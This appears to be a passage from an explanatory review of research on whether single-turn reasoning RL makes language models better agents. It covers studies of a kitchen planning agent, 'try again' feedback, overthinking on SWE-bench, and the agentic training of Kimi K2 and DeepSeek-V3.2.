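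Scores were much lower when the scaffold packed all the earlier results into one new prompt at each step than when it continued the conversation. This is surprising because a single self-contained prompt is closer to the format of R1's training questions. R1 also wrote very long chains of thought at each step, even on some simple tasks, and often jumped between ideas without following up the promising ones.

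The result is compatible with the limits on tool use that DeepSeek reported, because the experimenter supplied what DeepSeek had left out. But R1 went through several kinds of training, so the experiment can't show that reasoning RL caused the model's success.

### Cooking one step at a time

Single-turn training can also teach a model to choose actions, if the questions are about actions. In *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated kitchen where an agent has to prepare and assemble burgers. They had a 70-billion-weight Llama model cook each recipe many times and kept the successful runs with the fewest steps, about 100 per recipe.

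They then cut the runs into separate questions. Each one gives the state of the kitchen and the valid actions, and asks for the next action. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights first to imitate the runs, then to answer the questions with GRPO. Matching the larger model's action earned 0.9 of the reward, and following the format earned 0.1. The model did not interact with the kitchen during the reinforcement learning.

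The table gives the share of recipes completed in ten new kitchen layouts, with three trials of each.

| Recipe | Small model after imitation | Small model after single-turn RL | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger | 30% | 73% | 53% |
| Cheeseburger | 57% | 70% | 73% |
| Double cheeseburger | 13% | 30% | 20% |

With 30 attempts behind each figure, the gain on cheeseburgers is only four attempts, but the gain on burgers is 13.

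The theory behind the method explains why better single steps can pay off so well. Let r(s, a) be 1 if action a in state s matches the shortest successful run and 0 otherwise. The probability Pₜ of finishing in the fewest possible steps is then

Pₜ(s) = E[r(s, a) · Pₜ₊₁(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. The probabilities multiply, so a model that matches with probability q at each of n steps finishes with probability qⁿ. Over ten steps, raising q from 0.90 to 0.97 raises the chance of finishing from 35% to 74%.

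Hu and colleagues also prove a weak lower bound on success after training. The success probability falls by no more than 4δ for each remaining step, where δ limits how differently a policy behaves in matching training and test states. With δ = 0.01 and ten steps remaining, success could still fall by as much as 40 percentage points, so the evidence for an improvement comes from the experiment.

Training on the hardest recipe carried over to the easier ones. The model trained on double cheeseburgers completed 50% of the burgers and 37% of the cheeseburgers, while the model trained on burgers completed none of the harder recipes. However, Wang and Ammanabrolu, who trained agents through multi-turn interaction, report promising transfer from simpler environments to more complex ones.

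By the standard of the first observation, the kitchen questions had no environment during reinforcement learning. They still taught an agent's skill because their answer key came from an agent that had acted in the kitchen, and the researchers had selected its runs based on their results. The key therefore reflected the consequences of actions before GRPO began. A mathematics answer key contains no such information, so the experiment shows that single-turn episodes can train an agent but leaves open whether mathematics questions can.

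### Repeating a wrong answer

In the simplest loop for a mathematics problem, a user replies "try again" to every wrong answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, trained copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, allowing either one attempt per problem or up to five or ten. When the single-attempt copy failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer all five times in nearly 70% of cases.

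The share of distinct answers also fell in models that other groups had trained on single turns, from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion parameters and from 57.6% to 51.7% in one with 7 billion.

Liu, Wang and colleagues say this happens because training concentrates probability on fewer answers. If a model ignores the feedback and gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.93 each time, it will give that answer five times in a row with probability 0.93⁵, or about 70%. So a model can repeat itself without actively resisting feedback. A model that used the feedback would at least rule out the answer it had just given, but single-turn training never rewards this because no episode contains a rejected answer.

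Single-turn training nevertheless made the model much better over five attempts, because the gain from better first answers outweighed the loss from poorer revision. The original model solved 52.3% of the test problems, the single-turn copy solved 79.7%, and the copy trained on five turns solved 88.5%.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* that this comparison was unfair, because the single-turn copy made five independent attempts while the multi-turn copy could see its earlier mistakes. Their objection applies to the headline gain of up to 14%. In another test, where all copies had five turns, multi-turn training had a smaller advantage of a little over 6% in relative terms.

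In experiments on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, single-turn and multi-turn training produced similar results over eight turns. The models trained on multiple turns did worse when they had to answer without feedback. This drop in performance was smaller when the reward for a correct answer was 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third, which favored answering correctly on the first turn.

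The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. GSM8K is easy enough to leave little room for revision, and even in the "try again" study the multi-turn copy led there by only 95.3% to 93.0%. Liu, Song and colleagues also set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable token, so eight independent attempts should be nearly identical. The single-turn copy did about as well with these as with eight turns of feedback, so it seems to have gained little from feedback that its answer was wrong. The remaining dispute is whether practice at revision must lower accuracy on the first attempt.

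### Thinking instead of looking

Poor revision matters more when the feedback comes from a computer system that the model can only partly see. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, ran 19 models in the same scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 3,908 runs from 0 to 10 on how much the agent relied on its own reasoning when it should have checked the environment.

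Agents received high ratings if they made elaborate plans but did little, issued several dependent commands before seeing the result of the first, or stopped because they had predicted the outcome. The average rating was 3.5 for reasoning models and 2.2 for other models. Models with higher ratings fixed fewer faults.

Closer comparisons give little support to the idea that this is a harmful side effect of reasoning RL. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 2.28, and Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size, scored 2.31. The full DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. But a family of smaller models based on R1 averaged 6.7, clearly higher than the 5.0 average for ordinary Qwen2.5 models. DeepSeek had fine-tuned those smaller models on R1's outputs without training them with reinforcement learning. They may have learned to produce long reasoning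 without learning to use it.

The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is also relevant to R1's success with GAIA. Cuadron and colleagues note that R1 and V3 perform similarly on software-engineering benchmarks. At least in that kind of agentic work, R1's large gain over V3 in mathematics did not make it a much better agent.

Some of the weakness may come from the interface. When o1 had to write its commands as ordinary text, it repaired 29.1% of the faults. With its built-in format for tool calls, it repaired 47.7%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. On another benchmark, the same change raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%. A poor result in a scaffold can therefore understate a model's ability, by an amount that varies from task to task.

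### What practice in the loop adds

Reinforcement learning inside the agent loop can teach a model to wait for feedback. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), language models control simulated robots by writing cells of Python code. Before training, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights typically wrote nine cells at once, so it chose a series of movements before seeing the result of the first. After GRPO on 45 task instances, it relied more on feedback, and its success rate on instances outside the training set rose from 18.8% to 44.1%. However, it also gave up or ran out of time more often.

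Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, looked for the source of such gains. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on several interactive tasks, including FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole, and DeepCoder-MT, where it writes programs over several turns. They then put the original and trained models in identical situations and compared their next actions. To study recovery from mistakes, they inserted a wrong action just before the models took over.

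| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Original model's success after an inserted error | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Trained model's success after an inserted error | 51.3% | 38.5% |

After training, the model was much better at recovering from mistakes, but its ordinary steps were no better and perhaps slightly worse. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for complete tasks rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

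A toy calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose a task takes ten correct steps. One agent makes a mistake at 10% of steps and never recovers, so it succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Another makes a mistake at 12% of steps but repairs two-thirds of them, so only 4% of its steps ruin the task and it succeeds with probability 0.96¹⁰, or 66%. But repairs take extra turns. If the scaffold allows only ten, the second agent can't finish when it needs a repair, and it succeeds with probability 0.88¹⁰, or 28%.

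Zhu and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of turns. The trained model clearly outperformed the original when it had plenty of turns, but its lead shrank under tight limits, and on some tasks the original did better. They reduced the problem by varying the turn limit during training.

The kitchen experiment's questions came only from successful runs, and its theory counts a task as a success only if it is finished in the fewest possible steps, so any mistake is a failure. The experiment therefore rewarded choosing a good next step, whereas training in the loop mostly taught recovery from mistakes. This fits the "try again" results, in which single-turn training improved first answers but not revision.

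Zhu and colleagues compared their model with its own starting point, not with a copy trained with the same compute on closed questions. The two "try again" studies trained one model both ways, but their environment consisted of a single line of feedback. None of these studies shows how much of the ability to recover from a failed command a model could learn from checking its own mathematics.

### What developers trained next

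By the middle of 2025, developers were training general models specifically to use tools. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its model of that name. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools and used language models to invent over 20,000 more, in areas such as financial trading and robot control. It generated thousands of agents with different sets of tools and gave them tasks with explicit criteria for success. A simulator carried out the tool calls, tracked what they changed, and sometimes returned partial failures. A judge model kept only the runs that met the criteria, and Kimi K2 learned to imitate those runs.

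Kimi K2 is a good agent even though Moonshot released it without the extended thinking of R1, so a model evidently doesn't need a long chain of thought to become one. But Kimi K2's reinforcement learning did include single-turn training on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles such as Sudoku, along with software engineering in real programming environments. We therefore can't conclude from Kimi K2 that a model can become a good agent without single-turn training.

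DeepSeek combined tool use with long reasoning in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. It generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for agentic tasks. It first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, including ones for mathematics, programming, logic, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. The specialists then produced training data for a single model. Finally, DeepSeek used GRPO on reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences together, because training on them one after another tends to make a model forget what it learned earlier.

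In *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, Junyang Lin argues that reasoning training targets the quality of deliberation before a final answer, while agent training targets continued progress in an environment. An agent has to decide when to stop thinking and act, which tool to use, how to interpret incomplete observations, and how to change a plan that has failed, all while staying coherent over many tool calls. A model that answers closed questions can mostly avoid these problems.

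The experiments support parts of this list. R1 failed to stop thinking when it deliberated at length over simple steps, and the robot model failed to wait for observations when it wrote nine cells of code. The repeated answers show a failure to change a plan. Lin also expects agentic thinking to replace much of the long, isolated thinking, even for hard mathematics, because a capable system should be free to search, run code and check its work.

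The developers' decision to add agentic training is weaker evidence that it differs in kind from reasoning RL. Practice on a task usually improves performance on that task, so a company would add agentic training even if reasoning RL already transferred fairly well. DeepSeek also used the same algorithm for both and rewarded final outcomes, which it checked with rules. The skills overlap too, since working out why a program failed is a reasoning problem. The two kinds of training probably teach many of the same core skills, with the habits on Lin's list learned mainly from interaction.

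Two DeepSeek models, V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale, could help measure the overlap. They come from the same line, but Speciale's reinforcement learning used only reasoning data. According to the model card for *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Speciale does not support tool calls. This doesn't show how well it would work as an agent, and the loop that ran R1 on GAIA didn't need built-in tool calls. Running both models in that loop would come close to comparing one base model trained with and without agent tasks, although DeepSeek also penalised long answers less in Speciale's training and gave V3.2 additional training on human preferences.
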